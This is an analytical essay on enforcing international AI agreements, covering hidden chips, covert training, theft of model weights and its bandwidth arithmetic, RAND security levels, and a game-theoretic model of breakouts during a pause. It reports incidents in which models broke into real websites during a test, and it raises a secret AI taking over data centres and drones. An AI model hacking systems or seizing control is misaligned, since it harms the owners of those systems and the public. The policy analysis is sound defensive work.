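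Most of the eight proposals also let inspectors demand to visit a suspected site at short notice, but as in Iran, the inspectors would first need to know where to look.

| Stage | What might reveal it | Why outsiders might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting chips | Gaps between production, sales and declared stocks | Records of older chips are incomplete |
| Building the site | Cooling equipment, power connections, permits | Smaller sites resemble ordinary buildings |
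| Training | Steady power use, heat, more staff | Other industries also use power steadily |
| Using the finished model | Unexpected abilities, leaks | The owner can keep its use secret |

### MIRI's treaty and training across many sites

MIRI has also drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets the strictest limits of the eight proposals. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, it would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. It would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP and of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. States would move their AI chips into monitored facilities, and chip factories that inspectors could not track would have to stop production.

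The limit of 16 chips follows from the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to do that much computation, while 1,000 would need a month. Two ordinary servers can hold 16 chips, so satellites could not help enforce the limit. Enforcement would depend on tracking the chips, and at first on finding those whose owners are unknown.

The low limit also helps with training spread over many sites. Developers can connect separate data centres to train one model, and Scher and Thiergart expect improvements in this technique to let many data centres act as one. A search for a few very large buildings would then miss some violations, so inspectors would have to count chips wherever they are, including in fairly small data centres.

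Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how much data can pass in and out of declared sites. The chips could still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but they could not efficiently join a larger training run. Undeclared sites would escape this limit, but a state that split its project between many places would have to keep more buildings and employees secret.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a different approach, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), on July 9, 2026. Its proposal, Plan A, is a year-by-year scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans, until 2040. *AI 2040* describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Without the deal, Kokotajlo and colleagues expect superintelligence in 2030.

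Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, summarises the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and find nearly all the existing ones. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing. Companies keep training models there, up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the limit at about the level of the best human experts and spend several years using AI at that level to study how to make more powerful AI safe.

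The AI Futures Project would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. As a last resort, each side could destroy the other's data centres.

According to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the first monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars, and the equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at only 5 to 20%.

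### How large a hidden project could be

The authors have published several figures for hidden chips, which describe different cases:

- Alexander says the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden.
- The project's analysis of covert projects, as a reader quotes it in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, considers a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents.
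- The scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project assumes about 500,000 H100-equivalents. One of the authors gave this figure in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, along with an expected world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029.

Alexander's 1.5% of 200 million would be 3 million. The median estimate is 0.75%, and the covert-project branch assumes 0.25%. The 98.5% figure is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the project's range, and the branch shows a smaller covert project than the median estimate.

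The same miss rate also leaves more chips hidden as the total grows. If inspectors missed 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would be hidden, and a run of 10^27 FLOP on them would take 95 days. If they missed 1.5% of 200 million H100-equivalents, 3 million would be hidden, and the same run would take ten days. Tracking 98.5% of chips would therefore do little to enforce a fixed limit in 2029, though it could still keep a secret project far behind everyone else, which is what Plan A depends on.

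### The chance that it stays hidden

The milestone in the analysis is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which surpasses human experts in every field. The analysis puts the chance that a covert project would reach TED-AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%. It gives about a 50% chance that the deal openly dissolves or weakens badly by then.

Their estimate combines a model of AI progress with a model of hidden sites. The secret project progresses slowly because it has about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. Anyone using the advanced AI systems in licensed data centres to help the project would also risk alerting the monitors there. Alexander writes that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. A reader inferred from the covert-project branch that the project would not reach TED-AI until about 2043, and the author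 who replied did not dispute the date.

Even infrequent findings are useful when T is this long. Suppose a project would certainly succeed after ten years and had a 10% chance of staying hidden until then. In the formula from Gan's model, e^(−10m) = 0.10, so m is 0.23 findings a year, or about one every four years. At the same rate, a project that needed five years would have a 32% chance of staying hidden, compared with 63% for two years and 79% for one year. These figures don't allow any time to respond after a finding.

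This rate is probably also higher than the real detection rate behind the authors' estimate, because some of the 90% must be projects that stay hidden but have not reached TED-AI by 2040. Their 10% would rise quickly if T turned out to be much shorter than they expect.

### Objections and replies

Public research would help a secret project under Plan A, because the project could read nearly every new algorithm discovered elsewhere. For this reason, Plan A calls for most progress to come from adding chips, while regulators slow the search for better algorithms. Algorithms can spread to a hidden site, unlike extra chips in a licensed data centre.

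The reply works only if regulators can control research. One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion doubts that regulators could slow research by more than a factor of two, because an agency would struggle to judge which of many small improvements mattered. Another participant says the co-author Romeo Dean has accepted that most of the slowdown must come from regulation, not from openness alone. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including some aimed at covert projects. But research needs fewer physical resources than training, so it is probably harder to monitor.

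A sudden breakthrough would shorten T more than steady progress would. One reader cites an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. On that estimate, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could already run more than a million brain-like systems, if anyone knew how to build one. The paper responds that people have long tried to copy the brain's methods without success, and that such leaps are rare. This suggests a breakthrough is unlikely, but if one came, T could fall from a decade to months.

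**The pause begins too close to superintelligence.** In the scenario, the deal takes full effect in 2030, about a year before an unrestrained race would produce superintelligence. A reader asked why a secret project would need more than ten years to do that one year's work. An author replied that the project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly 100 million used for AI research before the deal.

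If progress depended only on compute, a project with a thirtieth of a leading company's chips would need 30 years to do that company's next year of work. In the scenario, it takes about 13 years, presumably because the project can also use published research. At the same crude ratio of 30 to 1, the hidden project would need seven and a half years to finish if a pause began when the company was three months from the goal, and two and a half years if the company was one month away.

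The authors accept much of this objection. One of them writes in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* that covert projects are "much more worrying" if the deal starts after AI has begun to speed up its own development. This author thinks a deal that starts a year before AI can take over the coding in AI research would be safe enough, and that an earlier start would be better.

**The odds rest on judgement.** The estimates for hidden compute range fourteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.4%, even assuming that American officials carry out the plan competently. The project's members say they had different intuitions about covert projects and are still substantially uncertain. No state has ever tried to hide AI chips from an inspectorate, so there are no past cases to test the 10% against.

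The authors also expect detection to improve during the 2030s, with reliable lie detectors and AI systems that can check a site without revealing its secrets. One author considers such lie detectors about two-thirds likely in the scenario. Even without these tools, the authors think outsiders would very likely find a project of this size, but they are less sure.

Chips wear out, which works in the plan's favour. A critic in the same discussion thinks most would fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that could not get new chips would struggle to last a decade, though it could easily finish a 58-day run.

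The 10% is best read as a summary of the authors' assumptions. The claim that hidden chips are a small share of the total is more secure, because most AI compute is in data centres too large to miss.

### When a warning would be useful

Suppose the other parties need six months to respond. If the hidden site has 500,000 chips, the training run takes only two months, so they must have convincing evidence at least four months before it starts. With 100,000 chips, they could get that evidence up to three and a half months into the run and still respond in time. With 10,000 chips, they would have more than seven years from the start of the run to get it.

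Large projects therefore have to be detected while the state is collecting chips or building the site. Chip records offer the earliest warning. Construction offers a later one, as it did at Natanz and Fordow, and satellites are good at spotting sites of this size. A project small enough to escape satellites would need years for a run of 10^27 FLOP, which gives intelligence agencies and whistleblowers more time to expose it.

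Better algorithms weaken that protection. In the earlier example, they cut T on 10,000 chips from eight years to three and shorten the run to 11 months. A warning during the run would then be useful only if it came in the first five months.

A gap in chip sales records, however, does not prove that anyone is training a forbidden model, and the accused government can blame poor bookkeeping. To respond in time, the parties would have to agree in advance that undeclared chips are themselves a violation. Inspectors could then act on a missing shipment without first proving what the chips were for, just as enrichment above the Iran deal's cap was a violation whatever its purpose.

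### Whether one finished run would be decisive

A secret training run can break a treaty's limit without producing a capability that others can no longer counter. A run of 10^24 FLOP would violate MIRI's treaty but use less compute than GPT-4's training did. A run of 10^27 FLOP might only match models that companies already sell. In Plan A, a covert project has to experiment and train for years before it reaches TED-AI, so inspectors have years to find it.

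A state with 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents could run many copies of a finished model, but the other countries together would have hundreds of times as much compute. That disadvantage would matter less if the state's model were much better at AI research than any its rivals had. The model could help design its successor on the same hidden chips, so even a modest lead might grow.

The advantage from hidden chips depends on how much AI development everyone else is allowed to do. One of the people who wrote AI Futures Project's plan argues that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A, because the rest of the world would also have advanced AI. If all other countries had stopped AI development entirely, the same chips might put their owner far ahead after ten years or so.

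A critic replies that Plan A is the more dangerous case, because a superior secret AI could take over the many data centres, robots and drones that the plan allows. Without them, the AI's owner would first have to build factories and weapons, which other countries could see and bomb. Both arguments are plausible. A complete halt makes it easier for a hidden project to get ahead, but its owner would need longer to gain power from that lead.

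For most secret projects, the end of the first large run is probably too early a date for T. It is the right date if the pause began so late that one more run would produce an AI able to take over the remaining research.

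## Theft of a trained model's weights

A state that cannot hide enough chips to train a forbidden model might steal a trained one. Its breakout time (T) would then be only the time needed to copy the weights and start running them, which could be hours rather than the months that training takes. In a 2024 report, RAND, an American research organisation, called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work.

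Theft is also hard to notice because the owner's copy stays in place and still works. The kind of inventory check that would reveal diverted uranium therefore finds nothing missing. The thief also doesn't need to construct a large building or spend years buying chips. Most of the evidence is in records of who had access to the file and how much data left the network.

A theft also cannot be reversed once copies have spread. Iran could dilute its enriched uranium in front of inspectors, but a thief who deleted a stolen model could not prove that no other copy existed. The other parties can prevent the theft if they respond before the copying finishes. After that, they can only limit what the thief does with the model, mainly by restricting access to chips. If the thief already has enough chips, T ends when the copying finishes.

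### How long copying takes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit (10^9 bits) a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At one megabit (10^6 bits) a second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

| Rate of outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
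| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 19 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 185 days |

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, uses the second size for a leading model. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve all these times, but would usually reduce the model's quality somewhat.

Copying a file this large is trivial for anyone with unrestricted access to it, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Limiting the rate of outgoing data makes copying take hundreds or thousands of times longer, even if nobody recognises the intruder. Dean describes restricting fast connections out of data centres as the main step towards protecting weights from criminal groups and disloyal employees.

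Dean counts weights as secure against a given class of attacker if an attempt to steal them within two months would fail 95% of the time. This is close to requiring a T of at least two months. For a two-terabyte model, that would mean limiting an intruder's uploads to about 3 megabits a second, slower than many home internet connections.

The limit on outgoing network traffic cannot be zero if the model serves customers, because its answers have to be sent to them. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights. Limiting network traffic also does not prevent physical theft.

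The limit on data transfer that Scher and Thiergart proposed for declared sites would also slow a thief, but stopping a theft probably requires a much lower limit. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could still copy out a whole model in a day.

### How long intrusions go unnoticed

Limiting outgoing data helps only if someone notices the intrusion before the copying finishes. The response time (R) can be very short because an owner who discovers the copying in progress can disconnect the servers without consulting other governments. Whether the theft succeeds therefore depends almost entirely on the detection delay (D).

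Some recent lapses at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggest how long D might be. In April 2026, contractors at outside firms gained unauthorised access to several models, including one that Anthropic had not released generally. They had access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of finding out, according to a security blog's summary of the company's disclosures, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The contractors could use the models but did not reach the weights.

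For eleven months from May 2025, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were switched off for the contractors who rated Claude's answers. The same setting also disabled the records that would have revealed the problem. In another case, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during a test and broke into real websites in three incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

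None of these intrusions was a theft of weights, but each lasted long enough for one if the intruder had been able to reach the file and send it out quickly. The table gives the transfer rate an intruder would have had to exceed to copy a one-terabyte model before the owner noticed.

| Time before anyone notices | Example | Highest safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Contractors' access to Anthropic's models | 6.6 megabits a second |
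| 1 month | Dean's forecast for a Chinese theft | 3.1 megabits a second |
| 11 months | Anthropic's disabled filters | 0.28 megabits a second |

With a limit of one megabit a second, an intruder discovered after two weeks would have 15% of the file, which is not a working model. At ten megabits a second, the intruder would have finished five days before being discovered. A foreign intelligence service would probably take more care to avoid discovery than the contractors did, so two weeks may be too optimistic. Dean's one month is a guess about how soon the US government would learn of a fictional theft that had already succeeded.

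### Security against state attackers

RAND's 2024 report introduced a five-level scale for the security of model weights. A developer reaches a level if it can withstand the corresponding kind of attacker. Dean summarises the levels as follows.

| Level | Attacker | Budget | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 | |
| 2 | Individual professionals and capable hacker groups | up to $10,000 | |
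| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | up to $1 million | about 10 |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by state agencies | up to $10 million | about 100 |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | up to $1 billion | about 1,000 |

In April 2025, Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2, partly because about 1,000 employees worked directly with the weights. Dean thought Google might be at level 3 and expected American companies to reach that level in 2026. In the scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027. Getting from level 3 to level 5 then takes about a year of top-priority government effort. Security professionals polled at workshops for the forecast largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030.

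The forecast for 2026 was about right. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The rating came from two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was "even fully" at level 3.

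Anthropic's own account is stronger evidence, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that its protections were designed to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using new methods of attack. It added that no leading AI developer could reliably stop such attackers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company probably falls short even of its own standard, which includes protection against espionage teams at firms as capable as Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

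A small group can also break into a leading company's systems. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI using Claude. A break-in does not necessarily give access to the weights, which companies guard more closely than most of their systems.

Companies have taken some of the steps that RAND and Dean recommended. Anthropic lists ten protections for its weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. Anthropic withheld caveats about six of the ten from the public version of its report, so outsiders cannot tell how well they work or what the data limit is.

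A developer protected only to level 3 is exposed to level 4 operations, which RAND estimates states carry out over a hundred times a year worldwide. Rosen says that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow development. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require companies to do more. Nevo told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would affect only the small groups working directly with the weights, because most other employees do not need to read them.

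Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect. It is adding data centres run by several providers, some with weaker security than others, and AI is making attackers more capable. Blocking legitimate access to a model also makes theft more attractive. An agreement that made secret training harder would probably do the same, so negotiators would have to treat the security of permitted models as part of enforcement.

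### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, is the best-known case in which a rival copied a decisive technology and the owner found out too late. Two of its physicists, the German-born Klaus Fuchs and the American Ted Hall, spied for the Soviet Union. Hall volunteered to spy at 19.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1945 | Fuchs passes information about the design of the plutonium bomb |
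| August 29, 1949 | The Soviet Union tests a copy of the American bomb |
| 1949 | American and British intelligence identify Fuchs from decrypted Soviet cables |
| January 1950 | Fuchs confesses |

T was about four years, and D was about five months longer. The governments could not use the decrypted cables as evidence in court without revealing that Western agencies could read Soviet messages. Fuchs confessed only after a British investigator repeatedly let him believe he could keep his job. Hall did not confess, and the US government let him go. His spying became public in 1995, half a century after the theft.

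Catching Fuchs in 1946 would have stopped him from passing on more information, but the Soviet Union would still have had the design. The United States and its allies also tried to delay the Soviet bomb by buying up the world's high-quality uranium ore. The stolen design undermined that effort because it used plutonium. As *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains, the Soviet Union's poor ore was good enough for making plutonium, while separating enough uranium-235 for a simpler bomb would have been slower and more expensive.

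Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. David Holloway estimated that without them the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two to three years later than it did. Michael Gordin doubts that they saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen information so laboriously, but he accepts that the information removed a lot of uncertainty. Two spies had independently supplied the same design, which made a deliberate American deception less likely.

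*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* mostly agrees with Holloway, arguing that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. That seems reasonable, although Holloway's figure is a historian's informed judgement, not a calculation. Even a small saving of time may have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the United States from intervening.

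Someone who steals model weights might get results much faster than the Soviet Union did with the bomb design. T was four years in the Soviet case because engineers still had to build reactors and make plutonium after they received the design. Weights are a finished product, and the thief may already have the chips to run them.

Fuchs took something closer to what AI companies call algorithmic secrets, the methods they use to train and improve models. These are even harder to protect than weights. Dean assumes that a month's most valuable discoveries fit into about 10 kilobytes of text and that losing one kilobyte would be serious. Dean says that stealing this takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing the weights, but one kilobyte is two billion times smaller than the weights' two terabytes. An employee could memorize that much text. In a report on such secrets, RAND adds that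 developers cannot keep them in one secure place because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

### Chips to run a stolen model

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold a one-terabyte model. Even MIRI's draft treaty would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored, so a thief could use one to run a single copy of the model.

One copy of a stolen model could help plan a cyberattack or answer scientists' questions, and it could work on several tasks at once, but it could not replace the workforce of a large AI company. A state with 500,000 hidden H100s could run about 31,000 copies, though the model's owner would probably have far more chips.

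A shortage of chips also weakens the commercial motive for stealing a model. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. A thief is therefore more likely to want the model for its own use, for example to run it without the owner's safeguards.

Chip controls can do more against a thief who wants to run thousands of copies of the model than against one who needs only a few. They would have to be in place before the theft, since a thief with enough chips could start running the model as soon as the weights arrived.

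### How quickly a stolen model ages

A stolen model normally loses its value as other developers catch up. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show roughly how fast this happens. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on sale on December 3, 2026. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

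A thief who took the best public model that day would have had it for about three months before an equally good model was free to download. If a limit on data transfer had stretched the copying to 93 days, the thief would have gained almost nothing in general ability, though perhaps still a lead of about three months in cybersecurity. Slowing a theft can therefore be useful even if nobody detects it.

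These gaps probably understate what a thief could gain, because companies also have unreleased models. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed one that it planned to use only internally. Mowshowitz read one index of ability as putting it about a month ahead of the company's best released model, and he suspected the true lead was larger. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the released model.

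The gap between open and closed models may also be small partly because of distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. In September 2026, US intelligence and security agencies accused China of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Distillation does not transfer the weights, and the model's owner handles every request, so the owner has a better chance of noticing it than of noticing weight theft. If companies managed to stop distillation, open models might fall further behind, and stolen weights would stay valuable for longer.

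The compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance also falls over time. RAND reports that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a rate that would cut it to an eighth in two years. A run that takes 290 days on 100,000 hidden H100s today would take 36 days by then, so stealing a two-year-old model would save a state with that many chips only about five weeks of computing.

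An agreement to pause AI development would remove much of this protection. If nobody is allowed to train better models, a stolen model would remain among the best for as long as the pause holds. Continued research into algorithms might make that model cheaper to reproduce, but only for those willing to break the agreement. Weights that exist when the pause begins would therefore need stronger security than they would in an open race.

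### A model that can do AI research

A stolen model's ageing matters less if the thief can use the model to build a better one. Suppose the model lets researchers do s months of ordinary work in one month, and they use it for three months before it falls behind. They gain 3(s − 1) months of progress, which is six weeks if s is 1.5 and 27 months if s is 10.

Anthropic's best models were at the lower end of that range in mid-2026. The company said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). With s below 2, a thief who used the models for three months would gain less than three months. The gain would probably be even smaller, because a thief with fewer chips could run fewer experiments and would lack the years of experience that Anthropic's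 researchers have had with its models.

Values like 10 come from scenarios. If a model did reach that level, a thief who used it for one month before anyone noticed would have gained nine months. The thief could then train a successor that the owner had never seen and could not test. After that, how quickly the stolen model became outdated would no longer limit what the thief could do.

For today's models, the other parties could probably still limit the damage after a theft by restricting chips and continuing to improve their own systems. For a model that could do most AI research by itself, they might have to stop the theft before the transfer finished. If the model were one terabyte, they would have about three months to notice if outgoing data were limited to one megabit a second, but only about two hours over an unrestricted gigabit connection.

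## A secret advance during an agreed pause, calculated month by month

A government can also break an agreement by secretly resuming a national AI programme it promised to pause. It could use the data centres and researchers it already has, so it would not need to hide chips or steal a model. The economist Li Gan has calculated how long a rival would have to notice and respond, and how that time changes as the pause goes on.

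In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but continue their safety research. The pause begins when the leader has an "Automated Coder", an AI that can do all of a company's software engineering, and the two countries plan to pause for 36 months. At full speed, the leader would need 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to TED-AI.

Suppose the follower secretly resumes. Its catch-up time, the number of months it needs to match the leader's frozen AI, serves as the breakout time (T). The leader can respond only by restarting its own programme. The response time (R), which Gan calls the implementation delay, is how long that restart takes after a finding. If the detection delay plus the response time (D + R) is shorter than T, the leader is still ahead when it restarts.

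### Why a six-month lead lasts a year

In the model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up after the leader stops. The follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, so it slows down as the gap closes and there is less left to learn.

Let G be the gap in capability. Each month the follower closes an amount a through its own research, plus a fraction δ of whatever gap remains by learning from the leader. While the leader stands still, the gap therefore shrinks at a rate of a + δG. The catch-up time follows in three steps:

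1. The rate a + δG equals δ(G + a/δ), so the quantity G + a/δ shrinks by the same proportion every month.
2. If the gap starts at G₀, that quantity is (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) after t months.
3. The follower catches up when G is zero, which is when the quantity has fallen to a/δ. Solving for t gives

T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ.

For example, if the starting gap is 100 units, a six-month lead means the follower is moving at 16.7 units a month when the leader stops. If 13.3 of those units come from learning and 3.4 from its own research, the formula gives 12 months for the follower to close the gap.

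| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Monthly progress from learning | Monthly progress from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 13 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

The 12 months is an input to Gan's model, taken from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would take roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both figures are judgements. Gan worked backwards from them to find how much the follower must be learning from the leader. The answer is about 80% of its progress with a six-month lead, 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead.

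In the full model, the follower's own research also speeds up as its chips and AI improve. When this model is fitted to the same two figures, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader, which closes 10.6% of the gap each month.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. Four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. The gap stays the same while both comply, but the later a follower resumes research, the faster its research is when it restarts.

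Under the simple formula, *a* has doubled after one year of pause, and the catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to about 8.2. After two years, *a* is four times its starting value, and the catch-up time is about 5.1 months. The full model gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two.

Suppose inspectors need ten months to establish a violation. If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, they establish it two months before the follower would overtake the leader. If the follower cheats a year later, they establish it about six weeks after it has overtaken the leader, so even an instant response is late. Iran's breakout time fell because Iran exceeded the deal's limits, but in this example breakout time falls while both countries keep their promises and the visible lead does not change.

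An agreement could allow for this by requiring faster detection each year or by scheduling an earlier end to the pause. It could also limit the growth of compute, since in the model the catch-up time would stop falling if neither country gained research capacity. Better algorithms might still shorten the catch-up time. The AI Futures Project also worries that chips which pile up unused during a pause could make progress very fast if the agreement collapsed. For this reason, Plan A would let each side destroy the other's data centres as a last resort.

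### How much monitoring deters a breakout

The chance of a finding within the useful window, w = T − R, is again 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the average number of findings a month. How high that chance has to be depends on what a government expects to win and lose.

Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for having full control over advanced AI. If both comply or both race, they expect to share control equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then:

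- Both comply: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.
- One breaks out and nobody answers: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 for the violator.
- Both race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.
- One waits while the other breaks out: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the country that waits.

The last two payoffs make the threat to restart believable, because a leader that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

If the leader finds out in time, the follower ends up in an open race. Compared with that, an undetected breakout is worth 2.2 more and complying 1.5 more. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if

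2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, or mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

Gan calls this last number ξ and treats it as a measure of temptation. The condition for deterrence is then m ≥ ξ/w. A 12-month window gives the same figures as the earlier deterrence example, 0.032 findings a month and a 32% chance of detection in time.

Such a low chance is enough because, compared with complying, a government gains 0.7 if its cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. But a government that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of success.

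Keeping that chance, e^(−mw), to 10% over a 12-month window requires m to be ln(10)/12, or 0.19 findings a month. That is an average of one finding every five months instead of one every 31, which means six times as much monitoring. After two years of pause, when the window is 5.74 months, the same 10% would require an average of one finding every two and a half months.

### What the two countries would pay for

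Monitoring costs money and exposes secrets, but Gan's calculation includes only the money. Each country pays 27 times m, the level of monitoring in findings a month, and will not pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. Both countries would therefore accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. An agreement is "supportable" if that much monitoring is enough to deter cheating.

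As the window shrinks, the monitoring needed to deter cheating rises towards that limit. These are the baseline results if the leader can restart immediately (R = 0):

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of complying, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
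| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0. By month 24, enough monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. The least monitoring that deters a breakout equals the most the countries would pay for when the window is 0.383/0.056 = 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9 of the planned 36.

Cheaper monitoring postpones that date, and a slower response brings it forward:

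| Cost of monitoring | Last supportable month if R = 0 | If R = 1 month | If R = 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | never | never | never |

The agreement holds in month 31.8. Only 4.2 months of the pause remain by then, so the leader will restart on schedule before a secret programme could catch up.

In the baseline, each extra month of response time shortens the agreement by about four months. A response time of more than about five months would rule out an agreement from the start, because the catch-up time would have to be longer than 12 months. Meeting that limit would be hard, because a government would have to accept the evidence, decide to abandon the pause and get its researchers back to work within five months. The parties to the Iran deal took six years to use the penalty they had written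 into it.

The participation limit also shows that deterring breakouts is far from reliably preventing them. At the baseline cost, the most monitoring the countries would pay for still lets 51% of breakouts succeed. Holding successful breakouts to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Monitoring would have to become about 70% cheaper before either country would agree to that much of it.

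An early collapse would lose much of the benefit of pausing, because safety research takes time. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race. A mutual pause lowers it to 27% if it lasts 12 months, 7% if it lasts 24 and about 2% if it lasts 36. These results assume that the first country to reach TED-AI can end the danger from the other's programme. If both programmes run to completion, the chance of catastrophe is 79% even after a 24-month pause.

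The two countries can make an agreement last longer by also requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and verifying that it does. This makes cooperation safer and so more valuable. In Gan's example, the agreement then lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

Better security slows the follower by limiting what it can learn from the leader. If the follower learns from the leader half as fast, the initial catch-up time rises from 12 to 14.9 months. Plan A's requirement to publish all AI research would probably shorten it.

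### When the follower has more compute

In the baseline, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed at the same capability and date, the speed that 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. That seems too low for China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, very roughly a tenth of the world's frontier chips. Based on compute alone, the second and third rows of this table look closer to the real gap than the first, though research also depends on people and methods.

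| Share of the leader's compute that would match the follower's own research | Share of initial progress learned from the leader | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Catch-up time after 24 months (months) | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (baseline) | 81% | 12.0 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
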